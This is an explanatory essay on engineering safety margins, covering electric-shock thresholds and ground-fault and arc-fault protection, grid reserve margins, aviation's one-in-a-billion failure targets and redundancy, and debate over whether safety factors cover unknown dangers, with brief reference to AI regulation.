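Much of the danger of electric shock comes from being unable to let go. Household current makes the forearm muscles contract, and the muscles that close the hand are stronger than the ones that open it, so a person holding a live wire may grip it harder. The *let-go current* is the largest current at which a person can still release the wire.

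Charles Dalziel, an electrical engineer at the University of California, did much of the early research on volunteers in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Each volunteer held a small wire while Dalziel raised the current. Electronics World's *Mac's Service Shop* (1969), a column written as a conversation between two repairmen, reports that he tested 134 men and 28 women. The average let-go current was 16 milliamperes (mA, thousandths of an ampere) for men and 10.5 mA for women. Motivation affected the results as well as muscle strength, and the highest score came from a physiology student who had boasted of being as good as any engineering student.

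An average isn't a safe limit, since about half of people fall below it. Dalziel instead used the current at which 99.5% of people could still let go, which was about 9 mA for men and 6 mA for women. Hubbell's *Effects of Current on the Human Body* (2015) gives these and other thresholds:

| Effect of household-frequency current | Men (mA) | Women (mA) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slight tingling | 1.1 | 0.7 |
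| Pain, but almost everyone can let go | 9 | 6 |
| Average let-go current | 16 | 10.5 |
| Severe pain and difficulty breathing | 23 | 15 |

A ground-fault circuit interrupter (GFCI), which Dalziel invented, protects people from these currents by comparing the current flowing out through one wire with the current returning through the other. If some is missing, it may be flowing through a person into the ground, so the device cuts the power. Under UL 943, a standard from the testing organization Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the usual type must trip at 6 mA and must not trip below 4 mA, as the building official jar546 explains on the Building Code Forum.

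The 6 mA limit matches Dalziel's lower figure for women, with no added multiplier. The margin comes entirely from planning for an unusually vulnerable woman instead of an average one. Relative to the average let-go currents, the factor of safety is 1.75 for women and about 2.7 for men.

The limit looks more exact than the data behind it. A sample of 28 women is too small to show a one-in-200 result, so the figure depends on the shape of the curve fitted to their scores. The volunteers were mostly young and healthy, so it isn't clear how well the results apply to children, old people or the sick. The *Radiofrequency Radiation Dosimetry Handbook* puts the threshold for children at 5 mA, which is inside the range where a GFCI may or may not trip. A 5 mA safety limit was in use before Dalziel's experiments, so his data supported an existing number, a little like the flight measurements that were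 consistent with the 1.5 safety factor.

The lower limit is 4 mA because even appliances without faults leak a little current. Electrical Contractor, a trade magazine, reports that GFCIs tripped at 20 mA when they first appeared in the code in 1968, because many swimming-pool circuits leaked so much. That threshold was higher than the average man's let-go current. Unwanted tripping, which can turn off a freezer, gives owners a reason to remove a GFCI. It is still a problem, and UL Solutions has studied whether high-frequency leakage from modern appliances causes it.

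The margin also depends on time. A larger current can cause ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart twitches instead of pumping blood. Researchers couldn't safely find this threshold on volunteers, so Dalziel and W. R. Lee extrapolated from experiments on hundreds of dogs, pigs, sheep and calves. For a person weighing 50 kilograms, they estimated the current that 99.5% of people could withstand without fibrillation as

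*I* = 116 / √*t*

where *I* is in milliamperes and *t* is in seconds.

Suppose a person standing on wet ground touches a live part at 120 volts, and their body has a resistance of 1,000 ohms. The current through them is 120 mA. By Dalziel and Lee's formula, a current of that size becomes dangerous after about 0.93 seconds. UL 943 requires a ground-fault circuit interrupter (GFCI) to trip within (20 / *I*)^1.43 seconds, where *I* is the current in mA. Here that is about 0.08 seconds, so the factor of safety on time is about 12.

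A GFCI doesn't protect someone who touches the live wire with one hand and the return wire with the other. The same amount of current comes back as went out, just as it would with an appliance, so the GFCI doesn't trip. It also can't help someone who touches an overhead power line, and it doesn't prevent the initial shock, which can knock a person off a ladder. GFCIs also wear out. *Analysis of GFCI Data* (Greene, 2004) reanalyzed a survey in which home inspectors tested installed devices and found some that no longer worked.

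### Insulation

Manufacturers check insulation with a *withstand-voltage test*. They apply a voltage far above normal between the live parts and the parts a person can touch, and the insulation must not break down. A common rule for motors is to apply twice the normal voltage plus 1,000 volts for one minute. A 480-volt motor is then tested at 1,960 volts, about four times normal, and a 4,000-volt motor at 9,000 volts, or 2.25 times normal. The fixed 1,000 volts gives low-voltage equipment a proportionally larger margin, which it needs because lightning and switching can send large surges through low-voltage wiring too.

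A withstand test usually doesn't damage good insulation, so manufacturers can test every motor or appliance they make instead of destroying a single sample, as Boeing did when it tested the 777's wings.

Many power tools also have double insulation for redundancy. One layer covers the live parts, and a separate layer, often the plastic body, protects the user if the first fails. Some products instead use a single reinforced layer, which has to pass a harder test. For a 230-volt household appliance, the international standard requires reinforced insulation to withstand 3,000 volts in testing and an ordinary first layer to withstand 1,000.

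Two layers give much less protection if the same event can defeat both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If a double-insulated hair dryer falls into a bath, water gets in through the vents and reaches the live parts. In 1987 and 1991, a voluntary US standard added requirements for protection against immersion. *The impact of immersion protection requirements on hair dryer electrocutions* (2012) estimates that the requirements cut the rate of these deaths by 96.6% and prevented about 280 deaths by 2007. The analysis controls for the number of hair dryers in use and the number of homes with GFCIs, so it is unusually good evidence that this specific protection worked.

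### Keeping the grid running

Power grids need spare capacity because demand varies and power plants break down. Planners measure it as

reserve margin = (available capacity − peak demand) / peak demand

A grid with 120 gigawatts of capacity and a peak demand of 100 gigawatts has a reserve margin of 20%, equivalent to a factor of safety of 1.2. US planners commonly aim for a margin at which supply shortages are expected on about one day in ten years. They can estimate the margin needed from records of plant breakdowns and weather, much as the writers of building codes work back from a target probability of failure.

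PJM, the largest US grid operator, serves about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. For the year starting in June 2027, it targeted a reserve margin of 20%, but its December 2025 auction secured only 14.8%. Data centers had pushed up the demand forecast. A shortfall like this makes a blackout more likely during a heat wave or a cold snap.

A grid with enough total capacity can still collapse if a single line fails. Grid operators therefore follow the *N−1* rule, which requires the grid to keep running after it loses any one major element, such as a transmission line, a transformer or a generator. Operators on Europe's main continental grid keep enough fast backup to replace 3,000 megawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

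Great Britain's grid operator had sized its backup power to cover the largest single loss, which on August 9, 2019, was 1,000 megawatts. That day, a lightning strike on a transmission line set off several losses at once. An offshore wind farm and a gas plant failed almost immediately, along with many small generators, and the grid lost nearly 1,900 megawatts. Automatic switches cut off about 1.1 million customers, which kept the rest of the country supplied.

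### Did ground-fault protection save lives?

US electrocution deaths fell as GFCIs spread. These figures come from the ESFI, the Electrical Safety Foundation International, which promotes the devices:

| Year | Homes with GFCIs (millions) | All electrocutions | Electrocutions linked to consumer products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1975 | 13.0 | 1,224 | 562 |
| 1990 | 36.0 | 670 | 270 |
| 2001 | 51.1 | 441 | 180 |
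| 2002 | 52.8 | 432 | 60 |
| 2020 | 74.5 | 249 | 40 |

ESFI claims a 95% drop in deaths linked to consumer products since GFCIs entered homes. But the sudden fall in recorded deaths between 2001 and 2002 came from a change in how the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) counted them. Hnatov (2009), in *2004 Electrocutions Associated with Consumer Products*, explains that CPSC staff had gained access to most death certificates and could judge each case individually. The old method gave 180 deaths for 2002, and the new one gave 60.

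The later figures are also in doubt. Hanway, Massie and Seebruck (2023), in *Electrocutions Associated With Consumer Products*, estimate 90 product-related deaths in 2020, more than twice ESFI's figure, and count 281 electrocutions of all kinds. Total electrocutions are the better series because the 2002 change didn't affect them. Even with the higher count of 281 for 2020, total deaths fell by 77% from 1975, while the population grew by about half.

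GFCIs can't account for all of that decline. Product-related deaths fell from about 600 a year in the 1970s to about 200 around 2000, according to CPSC's *National Electrical Safety Month* (2002). Over roughly the same period, deaths from antennas touching power lines fell from 186 a year to 20. CPSC attributes much of that fall to standards that required warning labels and insulation on antennas. Antennas therefore account for about two-fifths of the overall decline, and a household GFCI doesn't protect someone whose antenna touches an overhead line.

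ESFI's *Ground Fault Circuit Interrupters* makes a much larger claim, estimating that product-related electrocutions would be 1,118% higher without the GFCI requirements. That would be about 500 deaths a year, roughly the level of the 1970s. The estimate in effect attributes the whole decline to GFCIs, including the parts due to fewer antenna deaths and the change in counting.

Karels (2003), in *Economic Considerations*, a CPSC memo, makes a more careful estimate of what more GFCIs would do. The proposal was to protect about ten additional circuits in each new home. Karels started with 196 product-related deaths a year, judged that more GFCIs could have addressed 47% of them, and used a UL estimate that the devices were 81% to 95% effective:

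196 × 0.47 × (0.81 to 0.95) = 75 to 88 deaths prevented per year

Karels valued each life at $5 million and spread the benefit over all US homes. With future benefits discounted at 3% a year, the benefit over a device's 40-year life was $86 to $100 per home, against a cost of $50. At a 7% discount rate, the benefit was $49.50 to $58.

The later change in counting weakens the case. If the benefit shrank in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be about $30 per home, which is less than the cost. That figure probably understates the benefit of GFCIs, because the deaths that CPSC stopped counting still happened, and a GFCI might have prevented some of them. But even with a well-understood device and decades of death records, whether the benefit exceeds the cost depends heavily on how an agency classifies death certificates.

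### The fight over arc-fault breakers

An arc-fault circuit interrupter (AFCI) protects against fires. A damaged wire or loose connection can produce an arc, a sustained spark hot enough to ignite nearby material, without drawing enough current to trip an ordinary breaker. The AFCI monitors the circuit for the electrical pattern of a dangerous arc. This is harder than detecting the faults a GFCI protects against, because there is no threshold equivalent to the GFCI's 6 mA. As NEMA's *Arc Fault Circuit Interrupters Using Advanced Technology to Reduce Electrical Fires* explains, the motor in a vacuum cleaner also makes arcs, and the AFCI must distinguish them from dangerous ones.

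The first AFCIs able to recognize different types of arc went on sale in 1997, according to IBHS's *Electrical Fires and Arc Fault Circuit Interrupter Protection*. The 1999 code required AFCIs for bedroom circuits in new homes, starting in 2002. The 2008 code extended the requirement to living rooms, hallways and similar spaces, and the 2014 code added kitchens and laundry areas.

Builders objected to the evidence and the cost. The National Association of Home Builders (NAHB, 2017) argues that the panel behind the 1999 requirement relied on CPSC reports whose fire counts were several times higher than later counts. But CPSC staff concluded that AFCIs were worth their cost even when added to older homes.

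The two sides also disagreed about the price. NAHB told The Dominion Post, a West Virginia newspaper, that a typical 2,500-square-foot home would need 21 AFCIs at an extra $61.47 each, or $1,291. Professional Builder's *What Arc-Fault Circuit Interrupters Mean to Homebuilders* cites an estimate of about $180 for a home of the same size, based on 12 circuits and an extra $15 each. Most of the gap comes from the price per device, so whether the rule is justified may depend on which price is right.

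States have had to decide for themselves whether to require arc-fault circuit interrupters (AFCIs), because the National Electrical Code binds only where a state or city adopts it. North Carolina's Building Code Council had been moving toward dropping the requirement outside bedrooms but kept it after the governor wrote in support, according to Claims Journal's *North Carolina Adopts Fire Switch Requirement for Building Code* (2009). One member, a builder, still thought the device wasn't worth the money. In 2015, Michigan's builders tried to remove AFCIs from the state code altogether, even though it required them only for bedrooms and they cost about $35 each, according to Michigan Public's *Home builders want Michigan to drop requirement for safety device* (2015).

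Alabama's builders objected more generally that homebuyers, not the government, should decide whether an AFCI is worth its cost, according to JLC's *Alabama Builders Push Back on Arc-Fault Requirement*. That argument works better for risks that fall only on the buyer. An electrical fire can also kill guests, later owners and neighbors, who had no say in the decision.

### Rules for equipment

The National Electrical Code governs how electricians install wiring, and standards such as UL 943 govern how products must perform. An inspector checks that the breaker matches the wire, but doesn't usually ask what people will plug in. Some uses, such as medical equipment, have their own rules, but otherwise people can put electricity to a new use without asking anyone. Whether AI rules should likewise depend on the use is a separate question from how large a margin the equipment needs.

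This freedom has sometimes been deadly, as in fractal wood burning, where hobbyists use high voltage to burn branching patterns into wood, often with parts from a microwave oven. Hanway and colleagues list no deaths from it before 2016 and 65 from 2016 to 2020. In each of the last three years of that period, it was the largest category of product-related electrocutions. A GFCI at the outlet usually can't help, because the oven's transformer separates the high-voltage side from the house wiring. The current through the victim returns to the transformer, so the currents the GFCI compares stay equal.

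## How does aviation use redundancy and failure-rate targets, and can they be checked?

Engineers make an airliner's wing stronger than it needs to be because the plane can't carry a spare. For systems that can have spares, such as pumps, generators and computers, US rules limit how often each kind of failure may happen instead of setting a factor of safety. The limit gets stricter as the consequences of the failure get worse.

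### What the rule requires

The main rule for aircraft systems is section 25.1309 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's current guidance for manufacturers, sorts failures by their effects and gives a maximum probability for each class:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
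| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

Each limit applies to one *failure condition*, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, and not to the whole aircraft.

The rule also forbids designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, so a manufacturer can't comply by relying on one extremely reliable part. The FAA makes a narrow exception for failures that any experienced person would agree won't happen, but it doesn't let manufacturers use probabilities to argue for that exception. It also treats several failures as a single failure if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent. For example, three computers don't provide enough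 redundancy if one leaking pipe could short them all out.

A backup also offers no protection if it has failed without anyone noticing. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which revised section 25.1309, explains that the old rules allowed an aircraft to have a hidden failure that could lead to disaster if one more failure occurred. Manufacturers must now eliminate such hidden failures where practical and limit how long the rest can last. Usually, the failure rate multiplied by the time the failure can stay hidden must be no more than 1 in 1,000. A backup valve that fails once in 100,000 hours would then need a check every 100 hours.

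### Where one in a billion came from

British regulators worked out the number in the 1960s for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. According to the FAA, they started from an estimate that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours. They attributed roughly 10% of these accidents to aircraft systems, so they reasoned that system failures should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours.

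Checking that total for a whole aircraft was impractical. The regulators instead assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

(1 / 1,000,000) × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the number ever since. Unlike the factor of 1.5 for wings, the number was derived from an overall level of risk that regulators wanted to achieve. But the estimate of 100 failure conditions was an assumption. If an aircraft had 1,000, and each only just met the limit, the total risk would be ten times what regulators intended.

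### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose an aircraft has three flight computers and needs only one. Each fails once in 1,000 flights. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three on the same flight is

(1 / 1,000)³ = 1 / 1,000,000,000

This is why redundancy is so attractive. Engineers can measure a failure rate of one in 1,000 by testing, and multiplication does the rest.

Now suppose that 1% of computer failures have a cause that disables all three at once, such as a fire in the compartment they share. If *p* is the chance that one computer fails and *c* is the share of failures with a common cause, then

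chance of losing all three ≈ *c* × *p* + *p*³

The first term is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The second is still about one in a billion, so it adds almost nothing to the total. The system is now about 10,000 times more likely to fail than in the first calculation.

Adding a fourth computer would barely help, because it would only shrink the second term. To bring the first term down to one in a billion, the engineers would have to reduce *c* to one in a million. Only one in a million computer failures could then also disable the other computers, and nobody has records of a million failures to check that against.

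Engineers can still make common causes rarer. They put computers in different compartments, give them separate power supplies and run their cables along different routes. The FAA asks manufacturers to look for threats to independence in each zone of the aircraft, including fires, leaking fluids, shared sensors and maintenance mistakes. Manufacturers must also consider outside events such as bird strikes and lightning. But this search doesn't measure *c*, and it can miss a cause nobody thought of.

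### Flight 232

On July 19, 1989, United Airlines Flight 232 was flying from Denver to Chicago when the fan disk in its tail engine broke apart. The plane, a DC-10, had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, each with its own fluid and pumps. Fragments of the engine cut the pipes of two systems, and the damage to the engine disabled the third. The DC-10 had no mechanical backup, so the pilots lost all their normal controls.

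The crew, helped by an off-duty instructor traveling as a passenger, steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, but the plane broke up on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died.

The hydraulic systems were independent in that a leak in one couldn't drain the others, but all three had parts in the tail, so something tearing through it could damage them all. The disk had contained a flaw since its manufacture, and inspectors had missed the crack that grew from it. The FAA later required changes to the DC-10 so that similar damage would leave some hydraulic fluid in the system.

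Under the current rules, the probability limits in section 25.1309 don't apply to engine rotors that burst out of their casing, so such a burst wouldn't show that the manufacturer had miscalculated a one-in-a-billion risk. A separate rule requires manufacturers to design the aircraft to minimize the danger from fragments. A manufacturer can therefore meet the one-in-a-billion limit without assigning a probability to every way of losing the aircraft.

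### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights the sensor in use gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

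The rule against single failures didn't prevent this because Boeing had misjudged the hazard. It had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic, assuming that pilots would recognize and counteract it within seconds. The rules allow a major failure to happen as often as once in 100,000 flight hours and to result from a single faulty part. In the accidents, the false readings also set off several other warnings, which the pilots had to make sense of while trying to counteract MCAS.

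The FAA's table depends on putting each failure in the right row, which is a matter of judgment. Whether pilots will respond correctly is also a matter of judgment, since the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. A manufacturer may assume a correct response if the crew can recognize the warning and the necessary actions don't overload them. After the crashes, Congress told the FAA to put more emphasis on documenting how quickly pilots respond to failures, which the FAA did in its 2024 guidance.

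Redundant computers wouldn't have prevented the crashes either, because MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do. Three computers given the same false reading would all have pushed the nose down. Comparing the two sensors would have shown that their readings differed, and Boeing added that comparison before the aircraft returned to service.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, call the MAX a typical, if egregious, example of how modern aircraft fail. They write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that a system met its safety requirements. The problems arose earlier, when engineers misunderstood the hazards or chose the wrong requirements. If they are right, regulators are very good at checking that an aircraft meets its requirements but much worse at checking that those requirements make it safe.

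### Why nobody can test for one in a billion

A billion hours is about 114,000 years. Even if a system ran for that long without failing, the result wouldn't show that it met the target. The chance of seeing no failures is

e^(−failure rate × hours of testing)

A system that fails once in a billion hours on average has a 37% chance of running for a billion hours without failing. One that fails twice as often still has a 14% chance. To be 95% confident that a system meets a target of one failure per billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure.

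Engineers could test many copies of a system at once, but Butler and Finelli show in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that this doesn't shorten the test enough. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, engineers running ten copies would wait an average of 114,155 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and these systems are so expensive that a test rarely uses more than ten.

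Another approach is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement in reliability. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. As programmers removed bugs from one program, its chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs had been removed. But finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing at normal speed.

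That leaves redundancy. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write their own versions of a program from the same specification. The aircraft runs all the versions and follows the majority. Suppose there are three versions, each runs once a second, and each gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two fail together in any given hour is about

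3 × (1 / 1,000,000)² × 3,600 ≈ 1 / 93,000,000

Butler and Finelli show that without assuming independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100, so the estimate depends almost entirely on that assumption.

Testing can't easily confirm that the errors are independent either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. But suppose a shared misunderstanding makes two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers who tested the system for 100 years would have about a 92% chance of never seeing a joint failure. They might then conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

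Redundancy protects better against broken hardware than against software mistakes. If two computers have separate power supplies and sit in separate boxes, it is reasonable to expect that a worn-out part in one won't affect the other. But two programmers working separately can make the same mistake, so their programs can share a fault.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programmers make the same mistakes. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to examine simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each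 other.

Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests, and they used different tests for each program to avoid filtering out the same bugs every time. They ran the 27 accepted programs on a million more random cases. They checked each answer against the output of another program that had already gone through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the rest gave correct results more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and the result was far stronger than that threshold required.

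Many of the shared mistakes appeared in programs from both universities, so having the same teachers doesn't fully explain them. One mistake involved checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if that point is at the end and 180 if it is in the middle. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people tend to make mistakes in the same places.

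Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, which does have limits. Most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degree programs. The programs were at most about 1,000 lines long and all solved the same problem. But the most experienced real-time programmer also made several mistakes that others shared. The experiment is strong evidence against assuming that versions fail independently, but it can't show how much dependence to expect in an aircraft.

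It also doesn't show that a second version is useless, as Knight and Leveson acknowledge. The Airbus A310 used two different programs to control its flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give a wing more lift at low speed. If the programs disagreed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. This can catch any error that only one program makes. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diverse versions make a system more reliable, but say it is very difficult to work out by how much. The question has become more practical now that AI has made it cheap to write many versions, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

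For complex software, the FAA relies on *development assurance* instead of a measured failure rate. Manufacturers follow a disciplined process for writing requirements, reviewing code and testing, and the process is stricter where errors would have worse consequences. This is a sensible response to the problem Butler and Finelli describe, but following the process doesn't establish that a program will fail less than once in a billion hours.

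### How do we know that airliners are reliable?

Airliners have an excellent safety record. Downer's *Book Review* of a work on airline safety notes that there were 51 fatal commercial airplane accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. The same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one for every 5.8 million. If an average flight lasts about two hours, that is roughly one for every 12 million hours, compared with the one severe accident per million hours that British regulators started from in the 1960s.

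John Downer, a sociologist of technology at the University of Bristol, thinks the official explanation for this record is wrong. In *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017), he argues that tests and calculations can't establish such low failure rates in advance, partly because a test never reproduces real conditions exactly. For example, regulators fire dead birds into running engines, but experts still disagree about which birds to use, how many, and how fast. Such small doubts matter much more for a claim that a failure will happen less than once in a billion hours than they do for an ordinary product.

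Downer argues that regulators can predict a new airliner's reliability because it differs little from earlier models. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, and airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft for many hours a day. Regulators can look at how earlier models performed, check that the changes are unlikely to make the aircraft less reliable, and expect similar results. Downer compares this to estimating the reliability of an army rifle from how often rifles of that type have jammed.

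This explains how regulators can predict reliability, but not how aircraft became so reliable. Downer attributes that to decades of investigating accidents and near misses and correcting their causes. Slow change helps here too, because a lesson about one design may not apply to a very different one. Manufacturers also often let the military try new technology first. Electronic flight controls and composite materials both spent decades in military aircraft before manufacturers used them widely in airliners.

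Downer's main counterexample is Concorde, the aircraft for which regulators had devised the one-in-a-billion limit. It differed from other airliners in speed, wing shape, materials and cruising altitude. Only 14 entered service, and Downer estimates that they made about 50,000 flights. One crashed near Paris in July 2000. That is a far worse record than ordinary airliners have, and Downer thinks regulators should have refused to approve the design.

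However, a single crash is too little evidence to estimate a crash rate precisely. With one crash in 50,000 flights, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 9,000 flights to one in 2 million. Concorde was probably less safe than other airliners, but its record isn't enough to determine by how much.

The Boeing 787 is a better example of what can happen when a manufacturer adds something new to a familiar design. It was the first large airliner to use lithium-ion technology for its main and backup power unit batteries. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, batteries on two aircraft overheated within ten days of each other. The whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours by then, so the rate was at least 200 times Boeing's estimate. Nobody died, but regulators grounded the fleet for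 about three months.

Service experience is also limited. Assuming about two hours per flight, the world's airlines take around 12 years to fly a billion hours, and those hours are spread across many aircraft models. Their record can show that accidents are rare overall, but usually not that a particular failure on a particular model is as rare as one in a billion hours.

### The regulators' answer

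Downer's criticism is strongest against the idea that regulators calculate an aircraft's safety from first principles, which the FAA doesn't claim to do in its 2024 guidance. The agency describes the probability figures as an aid to engineering judgment and states that they are not accident-rate goals. It doesn't accept a calculated probability below one in a billion as sufficient if experience shows that the failure can happen. It also lets manufacturers rely on the service record of similar systems, much as Downer describes.

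The FAA doesn't rely on calculated failure rates alone. Its main defense against a wrong estimate is to make manufacturers assume that any single part will fail, even if they have good reason to think it won't, and show that the aircraft can survive. This protects passengers as long as the engineers have thought of the failure and understood its consequences. That condition wasn't met in the Flight 232 and 737 MAX crashes.

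Downer and the FAA disagree more about new technology. Downer believes that making a fundamentally different design equally reliable means starting almost from the beginning, because the lessons of earlier aircraft don't carry over. The FAA is willing to approve new systems before they have a service record. After the 787 battery failures, US accident investigators recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to justify their assumptions and include appropriate caution when they use new technology. The 2024 guidance does this. If a manufacturer can't confirm safety-critical data or assumptions, it should build "extra conservatism" into the analysis or the design, or show that the uncertainty doesn't affect the result. The manufacturer can later use experience in service to justify relaxing some precautions, for example by checking a part less often.

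This gives advocates of strict AI regulation a better precedent than the one-in-a-billion figure does. The FAA asks for more caution when evidence is missing, even if no accident has happened yet. But it does so for new parts in a kind of machine airlines have flown for decades, and it expects the manufacturer to identify which assumptions are uncertain.

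## Do safety factors protect against what engineers do not understand?

The FAA asks for extra caution where a manufacturer knows that an assumption is uncertain. Many advocates of strict AI regulation want a margin for dangers that nobody has identified yet, which are harder to cover. AI should have a very large margin if engineering margins exist to cover ignorance, but a large margin might achieve nothing if they only cover variation that engineers already expect.

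### The case that margins cover ignorance

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of technology, argues that safety factors do protect against what engineers don't understand. *Safe Design* (Hansson 2006) starts with decision theory's distinction between *risk* and *uncertainty*. People decide under risk when they know the probabilities, as at a roulette table, and under uncertainty when they don't know them well enough, as when choosing between two dinner parties. Uncertainty also includes cases where they don't know what could happen at all. Hansson thinks that almost every real decision is made under uncertainty, and that treating the probabilities as known is a simplification.

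According to standard accounts of structural mechanics, Hansson writes, a safety factor compensates for five things:

1. loads higher than engineers foresaw
2. materials worse than they foresaw
3. an imperfect theory of how the structure fails
4. failure mechanisms that may be unknown
5. human error, for example in the design

Engineers can often describe variation in loads and materials with probabilities, but their estimates for extreme values depend heavily on which distribution they assume. Suppose loads average 100 with a standard deviation of 15. The chance of a load above 175 is about one in 3.5 million on a bell curve, one in 60,000 on a gamma distribution, and one in 15,000 on a lognormal distribution. The gamma and lognormal curves, both lopsided, look so alike near the average that engineers often don't have enough data to choose between them. Hansson calls this a major reason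 for using safety factors even where probabilities would be better in theory.

The other three items are possible mistakes in the calculation or in the theory behind it. Hansson points out that designers can't easily correct a calculation for the possibility that it is wrong. Extra strength can help even if they don't know where the mistake is.

*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, a paper for civil engineers, concludes that the probability of failure should replace safety factors, an idea close to the reliability index in modern building codes. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, argue that engineers need both methods. Probabilities help engineers set priorities and compare safety measures. But in most applications nobody can calculate an objective probability of failure, and they consider safety factors indispensable against dangers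 that have no meaningful probability.

In Hansson's most persuasive example, a shipbuilder designs a vessel that seems unsinkable, and an analyst calculates that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer would install them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong, in which case leaving them out would be disastrous.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the analyst in this example has understated the risk a thousandfold. The expected risk is then about 11 times the calculated one, and the cost per life saved falls from $1 billion to about $90 million. That is still far more than governments normally spend to save a life, so admitting some doubt doesn't automatically justify the lifeboats. Hansson could reply that nobody has grounds for choosing 1% over 10%, in which case the arithmetic can't settle the question.

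Lifeboats aren't a safety factor, though. They don't make the hull any stronger. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the literature on safety engineering and sorted them into four strategies:

- Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of containing it. A builder might use a fireproof material instead of keeping a flammable one cool.
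- Safety reserves include factors of safety and other deliberate gaps, such as the minimum distance between aircraft.
- Safe failure means that a breakdown doesn't lead to disaster. A train's "dead man's handle" stops the train if the driver lets go.
- Procedural safeguards depend on what people do. Examples in Hansson's *Safety Engineering*, an encyclopedia entry, include inspections, incident reports and letting workers stop a process they consider acutely dangerous.

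Hansson's argument about uncertainty supports having protections like safety factors, but it doesn't show that extra strength protects against every unknown danger. *Safe Design* notes that a safety factor is typically meant for one failure mechanism, as with the 777's separate factors for strength and lifetime.

### The case that they don't

Zipay and other NASA engineers give a much shorter list of what the factor of safety covers in aircraft and spacecraft: accidental loads above the limit load, bending beyond what the designers allowed for, and parts that are slightly thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance.

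The third item illustrates how narrow the intended protection is. Suppose a drawing calls for a sheet 2.0 millimeters thick, give or take 0.2. Under the space shuttle's rules for parts where strength is critical, analysts could use the lesser of the average thickness and 1.1 times the minimum, which here is 1.98 millimeters. A 1.8-millimeter sheet is acceptable but 9% thinner than the one in the calculation. If the load only pulls on the sheet, its factor of safety falls from 1.4 to about 1.27.

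Zipay and colleagues also list four things the factor does not cover, because they have often met engineers who thought it did:

- mistakes in the structural analysis or the computer model
- poor design, such as a badly shaped part or the wrong material
- ordinary variation in the strength of the material
- manufacturing mistakes, such as misdrilled holes or missing parts

If the spare strength happens to save an aircraft with a manufacturing mistake, they call that "merely a serendipitous occurrence."

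This seems to contradict Hansson's list, which includes bad materials, faulty theory and human error. Part of the difference is that aerospace engineers already allow for variation in materials by using strength values that nearly all samples exceed, so they don't need the safety factor to cover that too.

The rest of the disagreement arises because Hansson explains why engineers have safety factors at all, while Zipay and colleagues tell designers what not to rely on. A margin can protect against errors even though nobody should plan on that protection. If designers treat the factor as cover for their own mistakes, they may check their work less carefully and use up the spare strength before the aircraft flies.

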